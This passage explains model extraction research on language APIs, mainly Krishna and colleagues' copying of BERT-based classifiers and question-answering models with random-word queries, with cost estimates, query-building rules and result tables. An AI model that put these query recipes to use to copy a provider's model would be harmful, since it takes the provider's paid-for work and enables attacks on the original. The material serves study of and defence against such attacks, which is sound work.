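# Copying language-processing APIs through queries: the BERT and machine translation studies of 2019–2020

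## Language-processing APIs and what it means to copy one

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but cannot look inside. The copier sends the model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce them. Two groups of researchers showed that this works for models that process language. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied models that classify text and answer questions, partly with queries made of random words. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied the live translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran.

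Companies usually offer such models through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send inputs to a model on the provider's servers and receive its outputs. Customers have black-box access, meaning they can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but can't see the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), design or training data. Papers on the subject call the model behind the API the "victim model". The model trained on its outputs is called the "extracted model", the "imitation model" or the "copy".

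### What providers sold and what they kept back

Google's Natural Language API is a fairly typical language-processing API. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* lists sentiment analysis, which rates the feeling a text expresses, and entity analysis, which finds the people, organisations, places and products in a text and labels them by type. Customers can also buy grammatical analysis and sorting by subject. In its announcement of the sorting feature, Google Cloud quoted a data director at the publisher Hearst, which used the service to keep track of the several thousand articles it published each day.

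These services were cheap per request. A technical book from O'Reilly gives the price of sentiment or entity analysis as $1.00 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters each, after a free allowance of 5,000 units. Translation was priced by the character. When Wallace and colleagues calculated the cost of copying, Google charged $20 per million characters beyond the first 500,000, and Bing sold a $6,000 subscription that covered up to a billion characters a month.

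Classification services often returned more than a label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that the cloud services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, on which customers could train and query prediction models, all returned precise confidence values along with the label. A translation service returned only the translated sentence, with no information about alternative translations. Customers could not see the rest of the system, and Google did not even disclose which training algorithm its prediction service used.

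A provider has commercial reasons to keep it that way. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a commercial language model can require up to millions of dollars of investment in private data annotation and better algorithms. Computing is a further expense. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cite a Google model with 340 million parameters and a hardware cost of $61,000 per training run, and add that searching for a good design often costs more than the final training. The provider pays these costs up front and recovers them by charging per query. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, this fails if a customer can buy enough queries to build a copy and then stop paying.

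Copying a model can harm its provider in ways other than lost revenue. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the copier wants a working model, from reconnaissance, where the copier uses the copy to attack the original. Someone who owns a copy can read its parameters, compute how each output responds to small changes in the input, and use this to search at leisure for inputs that will also fool the original. A copy may also leak information about the provider's private training data.

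The 30 October version of Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2019) already barred customers from using its machine-learning services to build a similar or competing product, and from keeping translated text to train a translation system. Google could suspend an account merely for a suspected violation. These terms did not make copying technically harder, and the two studies set out to measure how hard it was.

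### BERT as a common starting point

Many language models of the period built on BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a model that Google trained on a large body of unlabelled text and then released to the public. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides of them, which requires no human labels. In the second stage, fine-tuning, a developer adds an output layer for a particular task and continues training on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Devlin and colleagues reported that a single additional layer was enough for leading results on a wide range of tasks.

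The larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers. It turns a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one per word, and each vector depends on the whole sequence. The task layer takes these vectors and produces the answer. In symbols, the finished model is

g(x) = f_φ(BERT_θ(x)),

where x is the input text, θ stands for the parameters of BERT and φ for those of the new layer. At the start of fine-tuning θ has the values that Google published, while φ is random. Training then adjusts both together, in small steps.

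A copier can download the same published values. If the provider's model is a fine-tuned BERT, the provider and copier start with identical parameters in 24 layers, and the copier has to learn only one small layer from scratch. The provider's own contribution is that layer plus the changes fine-tuning made to the other 24. Krishna and colleagues suspected that this shared starting point would make such models easier to copy than earlier ones, and in their main experiments they assumed that both sides use BERT.

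### The copying procedure

The procedure has three steps, whatever the task.

1. The copier assembles a set of inputs S. These can be sentences from Wikipedia, news text or, as it turned out, strings of random words.
2. The copier sends each input x to the API and stores the answer f(x).
3. The copier trains a new model on the pairs (x, f(x)), exactly as if the answers had come from human annotators.

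Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning. The copier looks for the model f′ with the smallest total error on the pairs, measured against the victim's answers rather than the truth. If the victim labels a hostile review positive, the copy learns to do the same. The copier pays for each query, so it wants S to be small.

Researchers had copied models through queries before, but mostly simpler models and ones that process images. Tramèr and colleagues used between 650 and 4,013 queries to copy logistic regressions on Amazon's service and decision trees on BigML's, and the copies matched the originals on every input they tested. The closest earlier work on language is *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks by leveraging public data* (2019), in which Pal, Gupta and colleagues copied small neural networks, each with a single convolutional layer, that classified film reviews, news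 items and questions.

Pal and colleagues used natural sentences from Wikipedia articles as queries and let the copier see only the victim's top answer. They sent the sentences in batches, training a provisional copy on the first batch and using it to pick the next, for instance by choosing the sentences it was least certain about. With 30,000 queries, the copies matched their victims on average 2.11 times as often as copies trained on random noise. Because noise worked poorly on these networks, the later success of random words against BERT is more surprising. Krishna and colleagues call this the only earlier attempt on language systems, although *ALDEN* (2026), a later paper on extracting private data, credits another group with copying a shallow text classifier in 2018.

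Training one model on another's outputs was already a familiar technique, called distillation. A developer who wants a smaller or faster model trains a "student" on the outputs of a large "teacher". Usually the same developer owns both, and so has the teacher's training data and can read its full output. Wallace and colleagues note that a copier is worse off in both respects.

The copier does not know what text the victim model was trained on, so the copier's queries will tend to be out-of-domain, or unlike that text. The victim may give badly wrong answers to such queries. Before these studies, it was unclear how much a copy could learn from them.

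The copier may also see only the final answer. If a sentiment model gives a lukewarm review a 55% chance of being positive, a student in ordinary distillation trains on both the 55 and the 45, and learns that the review is a borderline case. A copier who sees only "positive" has to train as though the victim were certain. The copier misses more in translation, because at each step the model assigns probabilities to thousands of word pieces and the customer sees only the one it picked. How much the missing probabilities matter depends on the task. In one of Pal and colleagues' experiments with small colour photographs, access to the full probabilities raised the match between copy and victim from 64% to 77% with the same number of queries, 10,000. Krishna and colleagues assumed in most of their classification experiments that the API returned probabilities, then repeated some of them with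 only the top label. Wallace and colleagues worked only from the translations.

### Accuracy and agreement

A copy can be good in two senses. Accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. A copy can score differently on the two measures.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
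|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Victim | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | **no** | **yes** |
| Copy | **no** | **yes** | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The errors are in bold. The victim and the copy each get eight of the ten questions right, so both have an accuracy of 80%. But they give the same answer only on questions 3 to 8, so their agreement is 60%. A copy that repeated the victim's mistakes on questions 9 and 10 would also have an accuracy of 80%, but its agreement would be 100%. A copy that got all ten right would agree with the victim on only eight. This last case is why Jagielski and colleagues say the two aims conflict whenever the victim is imperfect.

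Whether accuracy or agreement with the victim matters more depends on the copy's purpose. A competitor who wants to sell translations cares about accuracy and would prefer a copy without the victim's mistakes. Someone who plans to attack the victim needs agreement, because a weakness found only in the copy can't be used against the original.

Agreement is always measured on a particular set of inputs. Pal and colleagues define it for a data set D as the fraction of inputs in D on which the two models give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. A copy may agree with its victim on nearly every film review and diverge from it on legal contracts. Jagielski and colleagues call full agreement on every possible input functional equivalence, and they prove that testing for it is, in general, computationally intractable, even when both models' parameters are known. Recovering the victim's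 exact parameters from its outputs is a stricter aim still, and it is impossible for many kinds of network. Reordering the units inside a layer, for example, can leave the network's outputs unchanged, so the original order cannot be inferred from them. In both language studies, copying a model therefore means reproducing its behaviour on some range of text.

### Scores for answers and translations

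Tasks whose output is a phrase or a sentence need a measure other than the share of correct labels. For question answering, Krishna and colleagues use two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives credit for shared words. It combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "northern France" and the model answers "France", exact match is 0 and F1 is 67 out of 100. Either score can also measure agreement with the victim, using the victim's answer as the reference.

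The usual score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many of a translation's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a reference translation, and it penalises output that is too short. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the reference is "other places around the country had similar rooms", and the model's translation has "in" instead of "around". That harmless change lowers the sentence's BLEU score to about 59. Scores over a whole test set are lower still, because two good translators seldom choose the same words. The commercial English–German systems in the study scored between 28 and 33 on a standard news test. Wallace and colleagues also compute BLEU for the copy's translation with the victim's as the reference. This "inter-system BLEU" measures how closely the copy matches the victim, as agreement does for classification.

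### Simulated and live victims

Krishna and colleagues trained all of their BERT victim models themselves on public data sets and treated them as though they were served through an API, rather than attacking commercial products. For some tasks they had little choice, because Google sold no API for answering questions about a passage or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated costs for those tasks from Google's prices for sentiment and entity analysis. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier queried real services, but only models that they had trained in their own accounts.

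Wallace and colleagues also began by copying models they had trained themselves, then moved to the public translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran, whose design and training data they did not know.

Experiments on a simulated victim are cleaner because the researcher knows its training data and architecture, and can train five versions of it to see how much they differ by chance. None of this is possible with a live victim, but success against one is direct evidence that a commercial product could be copied. The BERT results apply to commercial services only to the extent that those services, like the simulated victims, ran on a fine-tuned public model and answered any text a customer sent, including nonsense.

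## Copying BERT classifiers and question-answering models with random words

Krishna and colleagues assume that the copier knows what task the API performs but has none of the text used to train the model behind it, which they call the victim. The copier therefore sends either RANDOM queries, which are strings of random words, or WIKI queries, which start from real Wikipedia text. In their abstract for the 2020 machine-learning conference ICLR, they claim that a few hundred dollars' worth of queries yields a copy that "performs only slightly worse than the victim model". This is a fair description of some of their results but overstates how well the copy did in others.

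### The four tasks

The simplest of the four tasks is sentiment classification on SST2, a public set of sentences from film reviews. The model receives one sentence and returns a probability for each of two labels, positive and negative.

MNLI tests natural language inference. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "all the shops closed at five", then "one shop stayed open until six" is a contradiction, and "the shops closed because of snow" is neutral, since the premise gives no reason for the closing.

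The other two tasks involve questions about a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text from the passage, so the model has far more options than a classifier does. A 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible stretches.

BoolQ has only two possible answers, yes and no, but its questions are harder. In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) took them from real Google searches, so the people asking did not know the answer and had not read the passage. They sorted a sample by the reasoning required and found that only 38.7% of the questions could be answered by spotting a paraphrase in the text, while the rest needed some inference. For example, the model might read that the San Jose Sharks had reached the Stanley Cup finals once and lost, and have to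 conclude that they have never won the Cup. BoolQ is also small, with about 9,400 training questions against MNLI's 392,702 training pairs.

Krishna and colleagues trained one BERT-large victim model for each data set, and tested both the victims and the copies on real examples that neither had been trained on.

### Writing the queries

All the words came from WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. For a RANDOM sentiment query, Krishna and colleagues listed the 10,000 most frequent words, chose a length from those of real sentences in the collection, and filled the query with words drawn from the list with equal probability. One result was "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society", which the victim rated 99.45% positive. For a WIKI query, they took a real sentence and replaced any word not on the list with a random one from it, so WIKI queries also contain some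 nonsense, as in "The hamlet was established in Light".

Tasks with two inputs needed an extra rule, because real premises and hypotheses share many words, as do real passages and questions. For MNLI, the copier makes a premise the same way as a sentiment query, then replaces three of its words at random to produce the hypothesis. In one example from the study, the premise "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come" became the hypothesis "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come", and the victim model classified the pair as a contradiction with 99.89% confidence.

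A SQuAD query needs a paragraph and a question. The example below is invented and much shorter than the real ones, but it follows the same steps.

1. Draw the words of the paragraph from the full WikiText-103 vocabulary, giving each word a probability that matches how often it occurs there. Common words such as "the" and "of" therefore turn up often. The result might be: "the river of 1987 in Orange was the station and album to by east a".
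2. Choose a question length between 5 and 15 words, say five, and draw that many words from the paragraph with equal probability: "station of album the 1987".
3. Put an opening word from a fixed list in front and a question mark at the end: "Where station of album the 1987?" The list has 22 entries, among them "Who", "Which" and "According".
4. Send both texts to the API. The victim has to return some part of the paragraph. If it returns "Orange", the copier stores the paragraph, the question and "Orange" as one training example.

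A WIKI query for SQuAD uses a real Wikipedia paragraph and makes the question in the same way. For a passage about the evacuation of Allied troops in the winter of 1915, the generated question was "For The proximity to the from untenable more?", and the victim model returned "Ottoman forces". BoolQ queries are made like SQuAD queries, except that the opening word comes from a list that includes "is", "can" and "does", and the question mark is left out because real BoolQ questions have none.

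These small rules strongly affected the results. Krishna and colleagues tried several ways of making MNLI hypotheses from Wikipedia sentences. When the hypothesis was an unrelated sentence, the copy reached only 52.0% accuracy, because the victim almost always answered "neutral" or "contradiction" and the copy learned little about entailment. When the hypothesis was the premise with its words shuffled, the victim mostly answered "entailment", and the copy reached 56.1%. Replacing one word of the premise raised accuracy to 72.8%, and replacing three raised it to 76.0%, because the victim then gave all three answers in reasonable proportions. Restricting the text to common words added almost two more points.

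On SQuAD, adding only the opening word and question mark raised the RANDOM copy from 71.0 to 79.1 F1. Sampling words by frequency had about as large an effect. In a comparison that used the paragraph lengths of the real data set, copies scored 80.7 F1 when common words appeared more often and 72.6 when all words were equally likely. The score was 52.8 when frequency sampling, the opening word and the question mark were all left out.

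The name "random words" is slightly misleading, because the queries have random content but a form that imitates the task, and a person had to work out which features of the form to imitate. Krishna and colleagues compared variants of the queries on the real test examples, which a copier in their scenario would not have, and the published scores come from the variants that did best. A copier could write a few dozen test questions by hand and probably reach similar rules for constructing queries.

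The choice of vocabulary also matters, and the wrong one can apparently make the attack fail. Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce Research repeated the MNLI attack in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots* (2020). When they replaced the Wikipedia vocabulary with one from research papers on COVID-19, the accuracy of their copy fell from 78.6% to chance.

Methods for copying image classifiers often search for inputs to which the victim model assigns two labels almost equal probability, since these reveal most about the boundary between the labels. This is difficult with text, because one can't change a word by a tiny amount as one can a pixel. In early experiments, Krishna and colleagues adapted a technique that swaps words to shift a model's output, but they had limited success and kept to the simple generators.

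### Results with one query per training example

In the main experiment, the copier sends as many queries as the victim had training examples. The table shows accuracy for SST2, MNLI and BoolQ, and F1 for SQuAD. The last row shows the result of the BoolQ attack with 50 times as many queries.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | RANDOM copy | WIKI copy | Agreement, RANDOM | Agreement, WIKI |
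|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | did not converge | 66.8 | – | 72.5 |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 | – | 84.7 |

The clearest result came from SST2, where a model trained only on strings of random words classified 90.1% of real film-review sentences correctly. This was three percentage points below the victim, which was trained on 67,349 real sentences. The two models gave different answers on about 7% of the sentences.

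The SQuAD copies may be more impressive, given the number of possible answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a much simpler model, a logistic regression, on real questions, and it scored 51.0 F1, while people scored 86.8. The RANDOM copy scored 79.1 without training on any grammatical paragraphs or questions. The WIKI copy, trained on real paragraphs and scrambled questions, came within 4.5 points of the victim. The gaps are larger for exact match, on which the victim scored 83.9%, the WIKI copy 77.1% and the RANDOM copy 68.5%. Some of the copies' F1 therefore comes from answers that only partly match the right one.

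The description "only slightly worse" is less accurate for MNLI. The victim gets 14.2% of pairs wrong and the RANDOM copy 23.7%, two-thirds more. Building the queries from real Wikipedia sentences improves the copy by only 1.5 points, compared with 7 on SQuAD.

Keskar and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap between victim and copy with RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT-large. Their victim scored 90.6% on MNLI, and a copy trained on random-word queries scored 84.3%. This confirms the finding independently, although they also had to train their own victim.

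Agreement is only slightly higher than accuracy in most rows, and it is lower for the RANDOM copy on SQuAD. All these figures are for real test inputs. The victim and copy agreed far less often on nonsense inputs.

### How much of this is better than guessing

Accuracy figures look high partly because a model can be right by luck. The clearest example is BoolQ, where a program that always gave the more common answer would get 62.1% of the test questions right. The victim model, which learned from BERT's pretraining and 9,427 training questions, scores 76.1%, or 14.0 points more.

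The WIKI copy scores 66.8%, 4.7 points above the floor, so it recovers about a third of the victim's 14.0-point gain. Simply dividing 66.8 by the victim's 76.1 would suggest that the copy was 88% as good. With 50 times as many queries, the copy reaches 72.7% and recovers 10.6 of the 14.0 points, or about three-quarters.

The same calculation works for the other tasks, though their floors are rougher estimates. The table below uses a floor of one half for SST2, which has two labels, and one third for MNLI, which has three. For SQuAD it uses the 20 F1 that Rajpurkar and colleagues report for a simple baseline.

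| Task | Floor | Victim | Share of gain recovered, RANDOM | Share of gain recovered, WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50.0 | 93.1 | 93% | 96% |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 85.8 | 82% | 85% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 20.0 | 90.6 | 84% | 94% |
| BoolQ | 62.1 | 76.1 | none | 34% |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 62.1 | 76.1 | – | 76% |

The success on the first three tasks holds up under this test. On BoolQ, however, the attack with RANDOM queries failed because training did not converge, meaning that it never settled on a working model. Krishna and colleagues left this result out of their main table and reported it in a footnote. They suggest two possible causes: a yes or no carries little information about a fairly complex task, and the victim model was itself not very good, so its answers gave the copier less to learn from.

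Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't separate them. Each SQuAD answer points to a place in the paragraph, which shows the copier something about how the question relates to the text, while a "yes" to a BoolQ question doesn't show which sentence produced it. As for the victim, Clark and colleagues got their best BoolQ result, 80.4%, by training BERT on MNLI's data before BoolQ's, and they put human accuracy at 90%. A better BoolQ model would have given the copier more accurate labels, but it's less clear that its labels for random words would have been useful.

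The smaller WIKI copy's 72.5% agreement with the victim also needs careful interpretation. A program that always answered "yes" would agree whenever the victim said "yes", so it would reach part of that figure without any knowledge of the task.

### More queries and fewer queries

In practice, a copier can send more or fewer queries than the provider had training examples. Krishna and colleagues varied the number of queries from a tenth of the size of the original training set to ten times its size. For comparison, they also trained models with the victim's architecture on parts of the real data. In the table, 1× means as many queries as original training examples, and the scores are again accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD.

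| Task and training data | 0.1× | 0.2× | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, real data | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 | – | – | – |
| SST2, WIKI queries | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| SST2, RANDOM queries | 75.9 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| MNLI, real data | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | – | – | – |
| MNLI, WIKI queries | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
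| MNLI, RANDOM queries | 59.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| SQuAD, real data | 84.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | – | – | – |
| SQuAD, WIKI queries | 72.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| SQuAD, RANDOM queries | 60.6 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| BoolQ, real data | 63.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 76.1 | – | – | – |
| BoolQ, WIKI queries | 62.1 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

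On SST2, about 6,700 WIKI queries, a tenth of the size of the original data set, already give 89.6% accuracy, and queries beyond half its size change almost nothing. Random words need more queries, giving 75.9% at a tenth of the data set's size and 87.5% at a fifth. On MNLI, most of the gain comes before the number of queries reaches half the size of the original data set, and adding more of either kind stops helping at about five times its size. The slight drops at ten times may be chance.

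On SQuAD, by contrast, the RANDOM copy is still improving at ten times the data, gaining 6.7 points between 1× and 10×. The WIKI copy ends only 1.2 points below the victim. The BoolQ copy also improves slowly throughout. It scores 62.1% with a tenth of the data, the same as always giving the more common answer, and is still 3.4 points below the victim with 50 times the data.

Krishna and Papernot summarised the work for a wider audience in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, leading with results from the larger query budgets. They quoted an F1 score of 85.8 for random words on SQuAD, which took about 876,000 queries. The score at the original budget was 79.1.

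The rows for real data show that a query is much less useful for training than a real example. On MNLI, a model trained on a tenth of the real training set, roughly 39,000 pairs, reaches 81.9%. No copy scored that high, even with almost four million queries. On SQuAD, the RANDOM copy needs about 440,000 queries to match a model trained on some 8,800 real questions. The gap is much smaller for WIKI queries on SST2. At a tenth of the data, using them instead of real reviews lowers accuracy by less than a point.

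A copier can make a more accurate copy with even a small amount of real data. Keskar and colleagues trained a copy on random-word queries and then continued training it on 1% of the real MNLI data, about 3,900 pairs. Its accuracy on a separate English test set rose from 77.0% to 82.9%, and with 5% of the data it rose to 86.2%. They didn't report the accuracy of a model trained on the same pairs without the queries, so it's unclear how much the queries and the real data each contributed.

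The simple generators work badly with fewer than a few thousand queries. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, copied smaller BERT classifiers using 120 to 960 queries that returned only labels. They report that random words did not work well but give no figures. Randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences gave unstable results. On SST2, 201 queries produced an average agreement of 67.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten runs. On a hate-speech task, 191 queries produced 45.2% agreement in nearly every run, as would be expected if the copy gave every text the same label.

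The researchers attribute the weaker results with few queries to an imbalance in the answers. Few Wikipedia sentences resemble hate speech, and when the researchers sent random text to an online hate-speech detector, one answer outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1. A training set of 191 examples may then contain only a handful from the rarer class. The imbalance matters less with tens of thousands of queries, because even a rare answer appears often enough to learn from.

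Choosing queries more carefully solves much of the problem. Dai and colleagues used a publicly available inference model to pick out Wikipedia sentences related to the task, such as those that fit the description "This is a movie review." They grouped these sentences by similarity and sent one from each group. With the same number of queries, average agreement rose to 82.5% on SST2 and 75.8% on hate speech. This supports Krishna and Papernot's expectation that more sophisticated attacks would do better than their own simple ones.

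### Labels without probabilities

Providers could try to prevent copying by returning only the label and withholding the probabilities. Krishna and colleagues tested this by repeating the WIKI attack on the three classification tasks with top labels only. The copies' accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ. Agreement fell by about a point on the first two and rose by half a point on BoolQ. They didn't need to test SQuAD, because its victim model already returned only a piece of text.

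The victims' high confidence may explain why hiding their probabilities made so little difference. Probabilities give a copier more information than labels only when the victim is uncertain. In the examples that Krishna and colleagues print, the victims are mostly close to certain, even about nonsense, with 99.90% confidence on one scrambled MNLI pair and 98.59% on one garbled sentence about coins. A copier who receives "entailment" instead of "entailment, 99.90%" loses almost no information. Some random-word queries got less confident answers, such as 76.54% negative, so hiding the probabilities might matter more for those.

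This test covered only WIKI queries, at the full query budget. Keskar and colleagues also tested random words, and reached 84.3% on MNLI with labels only. Dai and colleagues had difficulty with a few hundred queries, also with labels only, but they didn't run the same attacks with probabilities, so the missing probabilities may or may not have contributed. Hiding the probabilities is a weak obstacle, at least for a copier who can make tens of thousands of queries. It also makes the provider's API less useful to honest customers, who use confidence values to decide which answers to check.

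Keskar and colleagues also used their label-only attack to train a copy that started from a multilingual pretrained model. They trained it on random English words and the answers of an English-only victim model. The copy scored 77.0% in English and between 60.3% and 71.8% in fourteen other languages, although it had received no training examples for the task in those languages. A company that sells a service in one language could therefore unintentionally help a competitor build one in another.

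### What the cost estimates cover

Krishna and colleagues attacked their own models, so the costs in the results table are estimates of what the same queries would have cost at Google's prices. The estimate for SST2 is simple because Google sold sentiment analysis. The dataset has 67,349 short sentences, each counted as one billing unit. Subtracting the free monthly allowance of 5,000 leaves 62,349 units. At the rate on Google Cloud's *Pricing* page from May 2019, these would cost $62.35, which is the published figure.

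Longer inputs cost more, and many SQuAD paragraphs use more than one unit. The estimate of $115.01 for 87,599 queries implies about 120,000 units. Krishna and colleagues counted the characters in the original data sets, so their estimates assume that the invented queries are about as long as the real inputs. For BoolQ, the free 5,000 units covered almost half of the smaller attack, which is why fifty times as many queries cost 95 times as much ($516.05 against $5.42).

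The cost estimates for MNLI, SQuAD and BoolQ use the price of sentiment and entity analysis, because every victim model is BERT-large plus one layer and needs about the same amount of computing for inputs of the same length. The assumption about computing is reasonable, but prices also depend on other things. On the same price list, identifying the sentiment towards each person or product in a text cost twice as much as plain sentiment analysis, and grammatical analysis cost half as much. The estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

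Krishna and colleagues put their most expensive attack at around $500, a figure that covers the results table but not the largest budgets in the later experiments. At Google's 2019 rates, including the discount above a million units, querying with ten times the SQuAD data would have cost about $1,100 in a single month, and ten times the MNLI data about $2,500. A differently worded abstract of the same work on Google Research's website, titled *Thieves of Sesame Street*, gives a budget of less than $400, which would cover every attack in the results table except the enlarged one on BoolQ.

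Krishna and Papernot point out that several APIs allowed some free queries from each IP address, so a determined copier might pay less by spreading queries over many addresses. Visitors could query other models for free through ordinary web pages, and a program could imitate those visitors.

The cost estimates exclude the computing needed to fine-tune BERT-large on hundreds of thousands of examples and the time spent finding rules that work. They also exclude failed attempts, such as random words on BoolQ, where the copier would have paid for the queries and received nothing usable. The provider could also notice the traffic and close the account. Krishna and colleagues tested ways of detecting such queries in the same study.

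Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small beside the cost of making the data. Clark and colleagues say that labelling BoolQ was quite expensive because annotators had to search whole Wikipedia articles for evidence and read it carefully. Krishna and colleagues advise readers to focus on how low the costs are in general rather than on the exact amounts. They add two examples for which Google did publish prices. Having Google transcribe Switchboard, which contains 300 hours of recorded speech, would have cost $430.56. A million translation requests of 100 characters each would have cost $2,000.

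## Why random words were enough

Tens of thousands of strings like "circumstances meet via novel" were enough to train a model to classify real film reviews. Krishna and colleagues attribute this mainly to pretraining. Their experiments support that view but also show that the rules for writing queries mattered a good deal. Two other explanations seem less important. Shallow cues help on standard test questions, and random words can convey those cues, so the scores may overstate what the copies learned. Also, a copy that starts from the same parameters as the victim model may become more like it when trained on almost any input.

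### What pretraining had already supplied

Google also released a smaller version of BERT, BERT-base, with 12 layers. A copier who doesn't know which version the provider used has to guess. Krishna and colleagues tried all four pairings of provider and copier versions with WIKI queries.

| Victim | Copier's model | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
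| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

The copier's choice of model mattered more than the victim's. Against a BERT-large victim, a copier who used BERT-base instead of BERT-large lost 5.3 points on MNLI and 4.9 on SQuAD. A BERT-large copier lost only 1.5 and 1.9 points when the victim was BERT-base instead.

Two other copiers differed more from the victim, which was always BERT-large. XLNet-large is another pretrained language model, stronger than BERT-large on many tasks. QANet is a much smaller question-answering network whose 1.3 million parameters start out random. One version of QANet used GloVe, a set of word vectors already trained on large amounts of text, and the other had no pretrained parts. The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD.

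| Copier's model | Real questions and answers | WIKI queries | RANDOM queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| QANet with GloVe | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| QANet without GloVe | 70.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

With WIKI queries, the XLNet copy came within 1.4 points of the victim whose answers it had trained on. QANet with GloVe scored more than 20 points lower with WIKI queries than with real data. When QANet trained on real questions with BERT's answers, it scored 79.5, almost the same as with human answers, so the victim's answers did not cause the drop.

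QANet did nearly as badly with real Wikipedia paragraphs as with random words. Both kinds of query had scrambled questions, so QANet, which was trained from scratch, had no grammatical questions to learn from. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. A copy built on it probably had to learn only to answer a question by picking out a stretch of the passage, and could rely on pretraining for the meaning of the words.

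The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because QANet also differs from BERT in size and design. A BERT-large with random starting parameters would have been a better test. The two versions of QANet differ only in their word vectors, but their results are mixed. GloVe vectors added 9.0 points on real data, 12.7 with RANDOM queries and only 4.9 with WIKI queries.

Theory also suggests that meaningless queries can work when little remains to be learned. Suppose a teacher computes 3a + 5b from two numbers a and b. The queries (1, 0) and (1, 1) return 3 and 8, which is enough to determine both weights, even if no customer would send such queries. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves more generally that a linear student almost surely recovers a linear teacher's weights exactly from at least d inputs, where d is the number of weights. With fewer inputs,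 it recovers only the part of the weights that lies in the directions the inputs cover.

The linear case describes at most part of the process, because fine-tuning adjusts the rest of BERT as well as its final layer. If it changed only the final layer, which receives a vector of 1,024 numbers, a thousand or so varied queries might suffice, and it would hardly matter whether they made sense. But on SST2, with about 6,700 queries, the RANDOM copy was still almost 14 points behind the WIKI copy.

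Pretraining also doesn't explain why some attacks with a pretrained copier worked poorly. BERT-large learned little about MNLI from pairs of unrelated sentences and nothing usable about BoolQ from random words.

### What the query rules added

Changing only the rule for writing hypotheses raised the copy's accuracy on MNLI by 24 points. The copier used BERT-large throughout, so the gain came from the queries. Krishna and colleagues made the same comparison with premises made of random words from MNLI's vocabulary, a word list that a copier would not normally have.

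| Premise | Unrelated hypothesis | Premise shuffled | One word replaced | Three words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia sentence | 52.0 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| Random words from MNLI's vocabulary | 54.6 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 78.1 |

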